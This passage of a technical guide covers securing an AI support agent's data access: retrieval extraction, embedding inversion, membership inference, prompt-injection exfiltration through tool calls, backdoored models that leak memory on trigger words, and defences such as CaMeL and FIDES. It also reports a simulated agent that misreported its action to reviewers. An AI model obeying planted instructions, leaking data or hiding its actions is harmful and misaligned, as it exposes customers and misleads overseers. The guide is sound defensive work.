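The budget has to count searches, not user messages, because an agent may search several times to answer one question, and an attacker can word questions to make it do so. Zang and colleagues found that agents which review and revise their own answers sometimes leaked more than simpler ones, because the revisions led to more tool calls.

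### Tracking how much of the store a user has seen

Limiting the number of different entries each user can receive would be fairer than limiting queries, because a query budget counts a customer's 20 questions about the same prescription the same as an attacker's 20 questions on different subjects. The server can keep a list of the entry numbers each account has received, add to it when a search returns a new one, and stop returning new entries once the list reaches a limit L. Together, A accounts can then copy at most A × L entries, however many queries they send.

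Zang and colleagues call for defences that consider cumulative exposure, and their figures suggest how well such a limit might separate attackers from ordinary users. They sent several sets of questions to the same tool with 200 medical records:

| Questions | Records reached in 200 queries | Records reached in 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions from a language model | 21% | 33% |
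| Public health questions | 24% | 39% |
| Expert medical questions | 41% | 53% |
| ToolSiphon | 82% | not tested |

A limit of 60% would have interrupted the attack without affecting any of the other sets, but only after the attacker had 120 of the 200 records. A limit of 30% would have cut off the expert questions too. Real users probably differ from attackers more than this, because a set of exam questions covers all of medicine, while a customer usually asks about one or two conditions.

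*FactGate* (2026) describes the closest working example, a gateway for SQL databases that keeps a ledger of the data each task has exposed and enforces a budget on the total. It has gaps that a version for embedding stores would share. The ledger counts the items an agent has received, but not what somebody could infer from them. Each new task starts with a fresh budget, so the total released over several days depends on whoever approves the tasks. The gateway also reports to the agent how much each query added to the total, which reveals how far the query overlapped with earlier ones. An attacker needs this information to spread queries efficiently, so a search tool should keep its counter hidden.

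*Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) studies attacks that find out whether a particular document is in a store. It suggests watching for the opposite pattern, in which a session retrieves the same document repeatedly. The system could then ask for stronger authentication or give shorter answers. The paper offers this as a direction for future work and says it isn't a complete solution. This monitoring would also miss a good extraction attack, which avoids retrieving anything twice.

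Planted markers can show that copying is under way. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) presents CanaryRAG, which inserts random tokens into retrieved passages and checks the output for them. A model that copies a passage will probably copy the token too. Attacks like ToolSiphon and IKEA would probably go undetected, because the model answers them in its own words and is unlikely to include the token.

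For the support agent, the most useful of these controls is a lifetime limit on how many different passages each account can retrieve, because customers need only a small part of the index while an attacker needs most of it. If the typical customer sees 30 passages in a year, a limit of 300 would inconvenience almost nobody, and copying all 20,000 would take at least 67 accounts. A modest similarity threshold and a refusal instruction are easy enough to add, and they stop cruder attacks before any of that allowance is used. These controls don't suit an internal research assistant whose users are supposed to read widely. Its operator can instead set a high limit and have a person review the accounts that reach it.

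## Choosing what a similarity search returns

A limit on how many passages a customer may retrieve covers only the text. The store's response may also contain the number of matches and each passage's identifier, similarity score and embedding (often called a vector). If the search tool passes these fields to the agent, a user may be able to get them by asking.

| Field | What it can disclose | What the support agent needs |
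|---|---|---|
| Passage | The text itself | The few passages that answer the question |
| Identifier | Which records keep turning up together | A reference for citing the passage |
| Similarity score | Whether a particular text is in the store | Nothing, if the server applies the threshold |
| Result count | Whether there are records the user may not read | Nothing |
| Vector | Much of the original text | Nothing |

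The agent can cite passages as 1, 2 and 3 within a conversation, while the permanent identifiers stay on the server. If users saw the permanent identifiers, they could recognise the same record in different searches, and sequential ones would hint at the size of the store.

Match counts leak information when the software computes them before the access check. Suppose a pharmacy customer filters on a neighbour's name and a medicine, and the tool reports one match but shows no passage. The customer has learned that the neighbour wrote to the pharmacy about that medicine. The tool should count only the passages it returns.

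### Turning a vector back into text

A vector looks like meaningless numbers, so companies often treat it as less sensitive than the text. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that an attacker can often reconstruct the text, which is called embedding inversion. Given a vector e and the embedding model φ that produced it, the attacker looks for the text x that maximises

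cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try them all, so the attacker trains models to guess:

1. The attacker embeds millions of ordinary texts and trains a model to predict each text from its vector.
2. That model makes a first guess at the text behind the stolen vector.
3. The attacker embeds the guess and compares the result with the stolen vector.
4. A second model receives both vectors, the difference between them and the wording of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
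5. The attacker repeats steps 3 and 4 until the vectors match or stop getting closer.

In one example, the text was a sentence about a German glass artist. The first guess had the wrong birthplace and date of birth, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The fourth guess matched the original exactly.

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia texts word for word from the vectors of an open model, GTR-base, using up to 50 rounds of correction. Before correction, none of the guesses matched exactly. From the vectors of OpenAI's ada-002, a commercial model of the time, they exactly recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens and 8% of texts of about 81 tokens.

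Stored passages are often longer than that, so an attacker would seldom recover one exactly, but an inexact copy can still reveal sensitive details. In a test on 32-token clinical notes with invented patient names, the attack reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly but recovered 89% of the full names.

### What the attacker must have

The 2023 attack requires the vector and query access to the embedding model that made it. Many companies use the same few commercial models, and Morris and colleagues put the price of embedding five million documents at $35.

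An attacker may not need to know which model produced the stored vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained software to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, without any text that both models had embedded. The method relies on different models arranging texts in similar patterns. The software learns to produce vectors that resemble the known model's, preserve the distances between texts, and return roughly to their original positions when translated back. The attacker can then use inversion tools built for the known model.

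For the best pairs of models, this attack extracted some information from 80% of a sample of 50 company emails. An email counted if a language model judged that the output revealed anything at all about the original, and the reconstructions were rough. The attack also needs many vectors. For one pair of models, the translated vector was closest to the correct one out of 8,192 in 81% of cases when the researchers trained on 50,000 vectors from the unknown model, but in only 1% with 10,000. The pharmacy's index of 20,000 passages falls between these two sizes.

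Research in 2026 extended inversion to newer models and to attackers with fewer resources. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones, ignoring differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces. The health texts were questions about subjects such as symptoms, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess. But the attack used only five rounds of correction, so a more persistent attacker might recover more.

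*Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) removes the training stage. An ordinary language model proposes text word by word, and the attacker checks candidates against the embedding model, using about 2,180 queries per text. The output conveys the original text's subject better than its wording. For example, from a sentence about the BACnet protocol, the attack recovered the protocol's name and its use in building automation. The method did much better than the 2023 attack in the paper's comparison, but the researchers had trained that earlier attack on only 1,000 examples, not millions.

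Some stores index pictures of pages, keeping about a thousand vectors per page, one for each small patch of the image. In *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices*, Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026) redrew pages from those vectors alone, and software could read 47% of the original words in the result. When they used the redrawn pages as search queries, the original ranked first out of 19,252 pages 98.4% of the time. On a second embedding model, the original still ranked first 70.2% of the time, but the attack recovered fewer words than copying the most similar training page would have.

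| Attack | Vectors needed | Access to the embedding model | Training material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One | Queries | 5 million passages for GTR-base |
| Jha and colleagues | Tens of thousands or more | None, but needs another model | Unrelated text in the same language |
| Elaasar and Lopes | One | Queries | 8.8 million web passages |
| Kim and colleagues | One | About 2,180 queries per text | None |
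| Liu and colleagues | All the vectors for a page | A public copy | 683,000 public pages |

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) describes a method that needs the embedding model only during training, so the model's provider would see no queries during the attack. The reported accuracy of 76–81% per token was measured on the training data, so it doesn't show how well the method would work on stolen vectors.

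All these attackers start with vectors, which a customer who sees only the agent's answers does not have. If a thief steals a store that keeps passages next to their vectors, as the support company's does, inversion adds little because the thief can read the passages. Inversion matters most when a company sends only vectors to an outside search service, or deletes a document but keeps its vector.

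### Identifying the embedding model from search results

Keeping the embedding model secret makes some attacks harder, but search results can reveal which model it is. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the same public documents as the target and a list of candidate models. The attacker runs a question through each candidate and eliminates those that return different documents from the target. With 13 models and three results per search, 1,249 of 7,433 questions were each enough to identify the right model, even though the attacker saw neither scores nor ranking. Strings of random letters also worked as queries.

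A similarity threshold of 0.6 cut the number of such questions to 194 and stopped the random strings. It left search quality unchanged for one embedding model, but for another it reduced the share of relevant documents found from 54% to 2%. Hiding the retrieved passages from users also makes the attack harder, but users then can't check the agent's sources. This attack doesn't work in the same way on a private collection, because the attacker has no copy to run the candidates on.

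### Testing whether a document is in the store

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a particular document is in a store. The attacker may already have the document's text. For example, someone with a copy of a neighbour's email might want to find out whether the neighbour sent it to the pharmacy.

A system's answers alone can be enough to reveal whether it stores a particular document. In *Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Naseh, Peng and Suri (2025) wrote 30 natural questions about each target document that the system could answer only if it had that document. When set to wrongly flag 1% of absent documents as stored, the attack identified twice as many stored documents as earlier methods. It cost less than $0.02 per document, and simple detectors flagged earlier attacks' prompts up to 76 times as often as these questions.

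Even a 1% false-alarm rate limits large searches. If an attacker tests 1,000 documents and the store has 10 of them, the other 990 produce about 10 false alarms, so at best about half of the positive results are correct. The attack works better for checking a strong suspicion about one document.

#### When scores are visible

Similarity scores make the test much easier. Suppose the pharmacy's search tool hides tickets that the customer may not read, but still reports the highest score it found before hiding them. The attacker pastes in the neighbour's email, whose embedding is (4, 3). If the store has the same text as a single passage, the score is

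(4 × 4 + 3 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 1.00

If the neighbour's email isn't in the store, the closest passage might be (3, 4), with a score of 0.96. A score of 1.00 suggests that the email is there, even though the tool has shown none of its text. This works exactly only if the agent passes the email on unchanged, but a slightly altered copy could still score unusually high.

Exact scores can reveal a vector that the store never returns. With cosine similarity, each score gives one equation about the direction of the stored vector. In two dimensions, if the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 0.6 and 0.8 against a passage, its direction is (0.6, 0.8). An embedding with 768 numbers would take 768 sufficiently different queries, and the attacker would need to know the embedding model to calculate their vectors. The same record would also have to appear in every response, which the attacker could ensure if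 they can use a filter that matches only that record. The attacker could then try to recover the passage's text from the vector.

### Which controls stop which attacker

| Control | Against a user who sends queries | Against somebody who copies the database |
|---|---|---|
| Never return vectors | Stops direct inversion | No protection |
| Withhold scores | Stops attacks that use scores, but not those that use answers | No protection |
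| Round scores | Partial protection | No protection |
| Add noise to vectors | Little protection | Partial protection, if the text is elsewhere |
| Encrypt stored data | No protection | Protects a copy taken without the keys |
| Restrict export rights | Stops bulk copying through the agent's account | Reduces the number of accounts that can make a copy |

The search tool should never return vectors to the agent, even if the store supplies them. The agent doesn't need them, because the store has already made the comparison by the time the agent reads the result.

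#### Scores

The agent rarely needs scores either. It may use them to judge whether a passage is relevant, but the server can do that with a threshold. The threshold has to be fixed, because a user who can get the agent to change it can work out a hidden score by finding the threshold at which the passage disappears. By halving the range with each search, the user can narrow a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01 in seven searches.

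If the agent does need scores, rounding them is better than returning every decimal place. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.96 and 1.00 both become 1.0, so the attacker can't tell whether the neighbour's email is there. But if the closest other passage had scored 0.83, the rounded scores would be 0.8 and 1.0, and the attacker could still easily tell them apart.

*ScoreShield* (2026) adds calibrated noise to similarity scores in systems that match people's identities. It is designed for a single release of one person's scores. An agent answers repeated searches, so if each search gets fresh noise, a user could average the scores to cancel it out.

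#### Noise in the vectors

Operators can also add random noise to every number in a stored vector. Morris and colleagues measured how this affects search and inversion. In the table, search quality is the average score across a set of retrieval tests, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column shows how much the wording of the recovered text overlaps with the original, scored out of 100.

| Noise level | Search quality | Overlap with the original text |
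|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At a noise level of 0.01, search quality falls by only 2% and inversion mostly fails, but the attacker in this test did not allow for the noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the attacker first trains a model to remove the noise. At the same noise level, this raised the overlap score by about 154% compared with ordinary inversion, though the starting score may have been low. If it was 10, as in the table, the improved attack would score about 25, still far below the 80 possible without noise.

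Kim and colleagues also tested their attack against noise designed for differential privacy. The strongest setting roughly halved the attack's score for matching word sequences, from 25.6 to under 14, while the weakest hardly changed it. Noise weak enough to preserve search therefore makes the attack harder for a thief but does not justify treating the vectors as anonymous. It also does not stop a user from getting the passages through ordinary answers.

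*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) mentions another defence, which is to multiply all the vectors by a secret number. This is weak if the attacker knows about it, because dividing the vectors by their lengths undoes the multiplication without changing their direction.

For page images, Liu and colleagues found that either merging similar vectors or storing vectors in random order cut the share of words recovered from 47% to about 8%. But when a model restored the order of the shuffled vectors, the share of pages that could be matched to their originals rose from 3.8% to 93.5%. The researchers found no comparable way to undo merging.

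#### Encryption

Ordinary encryption of stored data prevents a thief from reading a stolen disk or backup, unless the thief also has the keys. It doesn't restrict the agent, because the database decrypts data for any account with permission to read it.

A company that doesn't trust its search provider can use encrypted vector search, in which the server compares protected vectors without seeing the originals. Some versions still let the server see which record identifiers each search returns. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *More Than You Expect!*, used those identifiers to infer what the records were about. They measured how strongly two records are linked as

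searches that return both / searches that return at least one of them

The result is 1 if two records always appear together and 0.25 if they share one search out of four. Groups of strongly linked records tend to concern the same subject, so a server that has subject labels for a few records can predict the rest. With 1% of the labels known, the attack assigned the right category to between 27.8% and 84.3% of records, depending on the dataset. For a clinic, the attack could reveal which records concern heart disease without exposing any text.

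Other encrypted systems hide which records a search retrieves, but need more computation and communication. They are worth considering if the subject of a record is itself confidential. They don't limit what an authorised user learns, because the user's side still has to receive a readable answer.

#### Export rights

The support agent's account should be able to run searches but not list every record, download vectors or create backups. Those rights should belong to a separate administrative account that the agent can't use. Otherwise, someone who steers the agent may be able to export the collection in one request and avoid the limits on individual searches.

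The same restrictions have to cover copies outside the main database. Elaasar and Lopes note that vectors also sit in memory caches and pass between services. They warn that a company that stores only vectors, to reduce the personal data it holds, may still have recoverable text. When the pharmacy deletes a customer's ticket, it also has to delete the ticket's vector, including any copies in caches and backups.

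## Stopping retrieved data from leaving through other tools

The support agent has to read order rows and passages to answer a customer, so some private data always reaches the model even when reading is limited. An outsider who has planted text in a ticket still needs a way to get that data out. Any tool that passes text from the model to somebody else can provide one, because the tool's arguments can contain the data.

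### Why each call looks normal

Suppose a planted ticket steers the agent while a pharmacy customer asks about a parcel. The agent looks up the customer's orders, which the customer may see, so the call passes its identity check. The agent then makes a second call of a kind it makes every day, with the order details in one of the arguments. The support agent can only post replies, but many agents could make any of these calls:

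| Second call | Ordinary purpose | Where the order details go | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a web page | Check a courier's tracking page | The end of the web address | The owner of the website |
| Search an outside service | Find a product leaflet | The search phrase | The search provider |
| Post a message | Answer the customer | The text, or the address of an image | The recipients, or the owner of the image's server |
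| Update a record | Add a note to a ticket | The note | Anyone who can open the ticket |

Checking one tool call at a time reveals little evidence of data theft. The first call reads data the agent is permitted to read, such as an order table, and the second sends a short piece of text. To detect the theft, software must trace the text back to the order table and check whether the recipient is allowed to read it.

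MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* also lists generated images and videos as possible carriers of stolen data. It covers poisoned tool descriptions too, which can change where a different, legitimate tool sends data when the user calls it for a normal purpose.

### The AgentDojo banking study

*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) measured how often planted text makes an agent send out data it has read during a task. The tests used the banking part of AgentDojo, in which an agent manages an invented customer's account. The planted text told the agent to email details such as the balance, address or password to an attacker. An attack counted as successful if the agent gave away any sensitive data.

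The researchers tried four versions of the text on 16 tasks with six models. Most models leaked data in about 20% of attacks, and Llama 4 did so in 40%. The rate depended heavily on what the text requested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of attacks that did not ask for the password. Requests for the password alone never worked on any model except Llama 4. When the text asked for the password and two other details, four of the six models gave away a password at least once. The models had apparently learned to guard passwords, but that does little to protect other sensitive data, such as a pharmacy's list of medicines.

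The team then added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. About 15% of attacks succeeded, with higher rates on tasks that retrieve account details or handle authorisation. Using a separate injection detector and repeating the user's request after each tool call had each stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks. Neither defence did so on the larger set, so a perfect score on a small benchmark is weak evidence that a defence works.

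All six models are out of date and newer ones do better, so the success rates are of historical interest only. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. Participants tried to cause a harmful action while leaving no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The competition covered many kinds of harm, so its rates are not directly comparable with those of the banking study. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), further rounds ran until August 2026, with scenarios that include theft of private data.

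*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo that splits each job among several agents. Attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. The researchers caution that the zero may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the test environment with attacks. If so, it may be less careful in an ordinary company system.

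As with the passport attacks, the chance of at least one success grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of succeeding, 200 independent attempts would raise it to 63%.

### Leaks that start with a web page

Many assistants fetch a preview as soon as a web address appears in a conversation. The preview includes the page's title and description, where an attacker can put instructions that the user never sees. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a user who asked only for a summary of a page. The model's input already contained a secret key, and the planted instructions were to put that key in a web request.

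The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and in none of the 120 runs with ordinary pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary looked harmless, so a developer who judged the agent by its answers would have missed them.

The conditions favoured the attacker because the model was small, the key was in plain view and the agent had minimal instructions. The rate is therefore weak evidence about current models. The comparison of defences is more useful, because a limit on destinations works the same way whatever the model does. Each row covers 30 runs.

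| Defence | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Markers around web content, labelling it untrusted | 30 |
| Instructions to ignore commands in web content | 20 |
| Markers and instructions together | 17 |
| List of approved destinations | 0 |

Two filters that looked for secrets in outgoing addresses also let nothing through. But the agent tried to send data in only 23% of runs with one filter and in none with the other. A filter outside the model shouldn't affect how often the model tries, so both results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

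Splitting the data can also defeat such filters. In half the runs, the planted text told the agent to send the key in four pieces. Splitting the key reduced the share of runs whose first request contained sensitive data from 96.7% to 26.3%, although the extra steps made the attack fail more often. Lan and colleagues recommend examining a session's requests together and limiting how many the agent can make.

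### Models trained to leak

The attacks so far depend on text that the agent reads while working. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, removed that step by training the behaviour into the model. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a free model that specialises in, say, livestreaming or medical care. The model behaves normally until a question contains certain everyday terms from that field. It then takes these steps:

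1. It reads the user's stored details through the agent's memory tool.
2. It encodes them and adds them to the address of what looks like a document search.
3. The attacker's server records the details and returns a relevant passage, so the answer is still useful.
4. The passage mentions subjects that may prompt the user to reveal more, such as how internet providers differ by region.

The researchers trained three open models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The trigger terms set off the leak in more than 94% of test questions. With triggers of two or more words, fewer than 0.3% of unrelated questions set it off, and the models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. A company trying out such a model would probably not notice anything wrong.

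Between 81% and 87% of the attacker's steering passages got past both a relevance ranking and one of two commercial-style safety filters, because the passages were relevant and gave no explicit orders. The researchers also calculate that five turns of conversation with a fully cooperative user would yield about 7.8 of 10 personal details. The estimate drops to 2.6 if the user has only a 50% chance of continuing as the attacker hopes at each turn.

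*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment strong evidence that the attack is feasible, but not that it is common. The attack works only if the agent can both read stored details and contact an unapproved server, and a developer can avoid giving it both abilities. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) presents a similar attack that sends data out through DNS. It points out that a defender has no malicious prompt to filter, because the instruction is in the model's weights. Limiting where tools can send data is therefore more useful here than inspecting what the model reads.

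### Approved destinations, links and images

The simplest limit on where retrieved data can go is a list of destinations the agent's tools may contact, which software enforces after the model has written the call. The list has to name exact destinations, because approving an entire file-sharing service, for example, would also approve any account an attacker creates there. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can take over part of an approved site, or use a page on it that redirects visitors elsewhere, so the software also has to check every redirect.

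Where possible, the model shouldn't write addresses at all. If the support agent's replies need a tracking link, the server can build it from the courier and parcel number in the order row.

Images and links in a reply can also carry data out, so the chat page should display replies as plain text and load images only from the company's own server. It should remove links to unapproved sites, because a customer has good reason to click a link in an official reply. Turning off automatic previews of incoming addresses would also close the entry point used in the eBay researchers' test.

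None of this stops data from leaving through an approved channel. In TrendAI's ticket and passport attacks, the data appeared in a comment thread and on a confirmation page, both belonging to the operator.

### Separating reading from sending

A stricter design gives private data to one agent and the power to send to another, as in TrendAI's ticket-sorting pair.

The separation fails if the agents exchange free text. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a coordinator, an agent that queried a database of job applicants and an agent that sent messages. Each had its own protection against planted text. A user asked the system to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted request to send the data to an outside email address. The coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted request, into its instructions to the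 messaging agent, which treated the whole text as an order from its user and sent both messages.

As a remedy, the researchers gave each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Software refuses any instruction that contains text from a tool, and the planning model in the receiving agent never sees the data. On their benchmark, this stopped the few attacks that had got past the individual protections.

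For the support agent, the reader could pass the sender only an order number, one of five delivery statuses and a date, and the sender could put them in a standard sentence. A misled reader could still report the wrong date, but it would have no field for the customer's address or order history.

### Human approval and TrendAI's assessment

An operator can also hold risky calls until a person approves them. TrendAI says the reviewer must see the call itself, not the agent's description of it. In one of its simulated attacks, a planted ticket made an agent encrypt every customer's email address, but the agent reported only that it had changed a ticket's priority. A reviewer who saw the command and the number of rows affected would have had a reason to stop it.

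The usual objection to asking users for approval is that they approve by habit. Lan and colleagues argue that asking about every web request removes much of the benefit of an agent, and that users can't judge whether a request described as a "connectivity verification" is genuine. TrendAI suggests asking only about bulk changes, changes to the database's structure and writes outside the agent's normal work. That suits the encryption attack, but it would miss a single web request containing one customer's orders. For leaks, it makes more sense to ask when private data is about to reach a new recipient.

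Approval is one of four controls that TrendAI considers reliable against its own attacks. The others are row-level security, separate agents for reading and sending that communicate in a fixed format, and a proxy that allows only listed database operations. TrendAI considers instructions to the model and injection classifiers weaker controls that make attacks harder but don't prevent them. It rejects lists of known malicious prompts because attackers can reword them, and it doesn't count on model upgrades because it reproduced the encryption attack on six models from three companies.

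TrendAI sells security products, which could bias its recommendations, although several of them are ordinary database features that cost nothing extra. A bigger weakness is that TrendAI gives no measured results for the controls it recommends. It correctly explains which step of each attack a control would block, but an attacker who knew about the controls would choose different steps.

### Information-flow control, step by step

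The controls above limit tools and destinations but don't track which data is moving. Information-flow control tracks it by labelling each piece of data and blocking any action its label forbids. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes confidentiality labels, which limit where data may go, from integrity labels, which limit what untrusted data may influence.

One way to write them is to record, for each value v, the set R(v) of people who may read it and the set W(v) of people who may have written it. When software makes a new value z from x and y,

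R(z) = R(x) ∩ R(y)

W(z) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

When a result z combines two sources, only people allowed to read both sources may read z, and anyone who wrote either source might have influenced it. Software may send z to a set of recipients P only if P ⊆ R(z), where R(z) is the set of people allowed to read z.

Suppose the pharmacy customer asks when order 1234 will arrive.

**Label each value.** The software around each tool attaches labels as the data comes in, using the login session and the database's own records:

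| Value | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's question | Customer, staff | Customer |
| Order 1234 | Customer, staff | Staff |
| Delivery policy | Everyone | Staff |
| An outsider's old ticket | Outsider, staff | Outsider |

Labels showing who may read each piece of data should carry through every step of the plan. Suppose the plan is to look up an order, find the policy and write a reply from both. Only the customer and staff may read the reply, because only they may read all its sources. If a model writes the reply, its label must combine the labels of everything the model read, since nobody can tell which parts the model used.

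**Check before posting.** The only recipient is the customer, who may read the reply, so the software posts it.

Now suppose the old ticket makes the model add an image whose address contains the order details. Displaying the image would send those details to the outsider's server, so the outsider is a recipient too. The outsider isn't allowed to read the order, so the software refuses to send the reply. The check catches this only if the software counts the owner of an image's server as a recipient, rather than treating the reply as plain text for the customer.

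The labels also cover replies that the company saves as tickets. The software has to either keep such a reply out of the shared document store or store the label with it and enforce that label in later searches.

These restrictions can block legitimate replies even without an attack. Once the model has read the outsider's ticket, only staff may read what it writes next, so the customer can't receive an answer. Researchers call this spread of restrictions label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of label creep in networks of agents, without a language model. Keeping sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread, while passing everything through a central coordinator increased it. No arrangement eliminated the problem, but the simulation had no way to relax a label, which a real system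 might have.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that reduces label creep by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation more restricted, FIDES stores it and shows the model only a name for it. The model can pass that name to another tool without reading the contents.

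Some plans depend on what the retrieved data contains. In the researchers' example, a user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner sends the emails to a second model, which has no tools and may answer only yes or no. Text planted in an email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain a new instruction.

With correct labels and rules, FIDES guarantees that no tool call directly carries data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, but it doesn't stop leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If an outsider can see which of eight pages an agent opens, each choice can reveal log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so seven choices are enough to reveal a six-digit order number. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking this too would mean banning almost any visible action after the agent has read private data. Limiting outside requests per conversation would at least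 slow the leak.

FIDES also assumes the model is honest. A backdoored planner would count as trusted, so the integrity rules wouldn't stop it. The confidentiality rules would still block a direct transfer, because the data keeps its label whoever decides to send it.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and none succeeded against FIDES with its rules on. Adding only the rules to the basic agent also stopped every attack. Hiding data mainly helped FIDES finish more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

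| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

These completion rates are also out of date, since they depend on how well an old model handled named values. With o1, a stronger model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

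The perfect security score also depends on correct labels, which the researchers ensured by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to guess which labels are right. FIDES, for example, takes an email's readers from its address lines, although somebody may have shared it more widely. An operator can reduce the danger by copying labels from existing access rules and treating unlabelled data as private and untrusted, so that mistakes block work more often than they leak data.

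### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the agent's plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its design. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details from emails or documents. An interpreter runs the program, records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks each tool call against the operator's rules before making it.

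Planted text therefore can't add a step to the plan, but it can change a value or affect which planned branches the program takes. If the plan is to email a summary to an address found in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can change the address, and only the rules on sources and readers can stop the message.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found gaps in how CaMeL tracks data. If a step that depends on a secret changes a variable, CaMeL restricts that variable. If the program skips the step, the variable stays unrestricted, even though its unchanged value can reveal the secret. CaMeL also doesn't track data through its retries of failed programs, so whether a rule blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. In some cases, CaMeL's software treated untrusted data as trusted after it was inserted into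 a longer piece of text.

Turning on CaMeL's rules cut the share of runs it completed from 66.7% to 37.5% on AgentDojo's banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Even with the rules off, CaMeL resisted all but one of 240 completed attacks, so the rules prevented very little on this test. However, most of the benchmark's attacks try to change the plan, and the rules matter more against an attacker who changes values within the plan.

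Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori, whose core has machine-checked security proofs. It completed 75% of the same tasks and resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks across three models. Randori can complete some tasks that would otherwise fail because the plan can state in advance which untrusted data the agent may act on, such as a bill the user has asked it to pay. Each exception weakens the protection, and Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, so the comparison with CaMeL favors Randori.

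CaMeL reduces task completion less with better models. In a separate test on industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran the test with no rules switched on, so the drop came from planning without seeing the data, not from blocking forbidden transfers. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL is also much slower than simple filters, because it has to write a program, sometimes rewrite it, and call a second model to read the data.

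A company can use the final check without the rest of such a system. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes software that intercepts every call that writes or shares data, even if the agent's model misinterprets the task. The software uses a separate model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, and that judgment can be wrong.

The support agent does a narrow job and can manage with simpler controls: plain-text replies, links built by the server, and a separate agent that reads old tickets and passes on fixed fields. It needs labels only for replies that the company saves. Full information-flow control prevents some tasks from being completed and adds delay, but these drawbacks are easier to justify for an assistant that reads a whole mailbox and can write to anyone, because its work follows no such fixed pattern.

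## Testing an agent's data access and monitoring it in use

An operator who has limited what an agent can read and send still needs to check whether the limits work. One tool may lack an identity check, or the agent's account may be exempt from row-level security. Ordinary use rarely reveals such faults, because honest customers ask only about their own orders.

### A test procedure

1. Set up a copy of the system with invented data and the real system's accounts, filters and permissions. Give each tenant marked records, meaning orders, tickets and passages that each contain a unique code.
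2. Write down which marked records each test user may see.
3. Call every tool directly, without the model, using other people's identifiers, blank filters and huge limits.
4. Run ordinary and hostile tasks side by side, with the same users and questions.
5. Search for the codes in tool results, outgoing arguments, replies, saved records and logs.
6. Count both the leaks and the legitimate tasks that failed.

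The direct calls in step 3 reproduce the worst case, in which an attacker controls the model. A script can try every other customer's number in a few minutes. If any call returns a forbidden row, the tool is faulty, regardless of how the model behaves.

For the support agent, the list in step 2 might begin like this:

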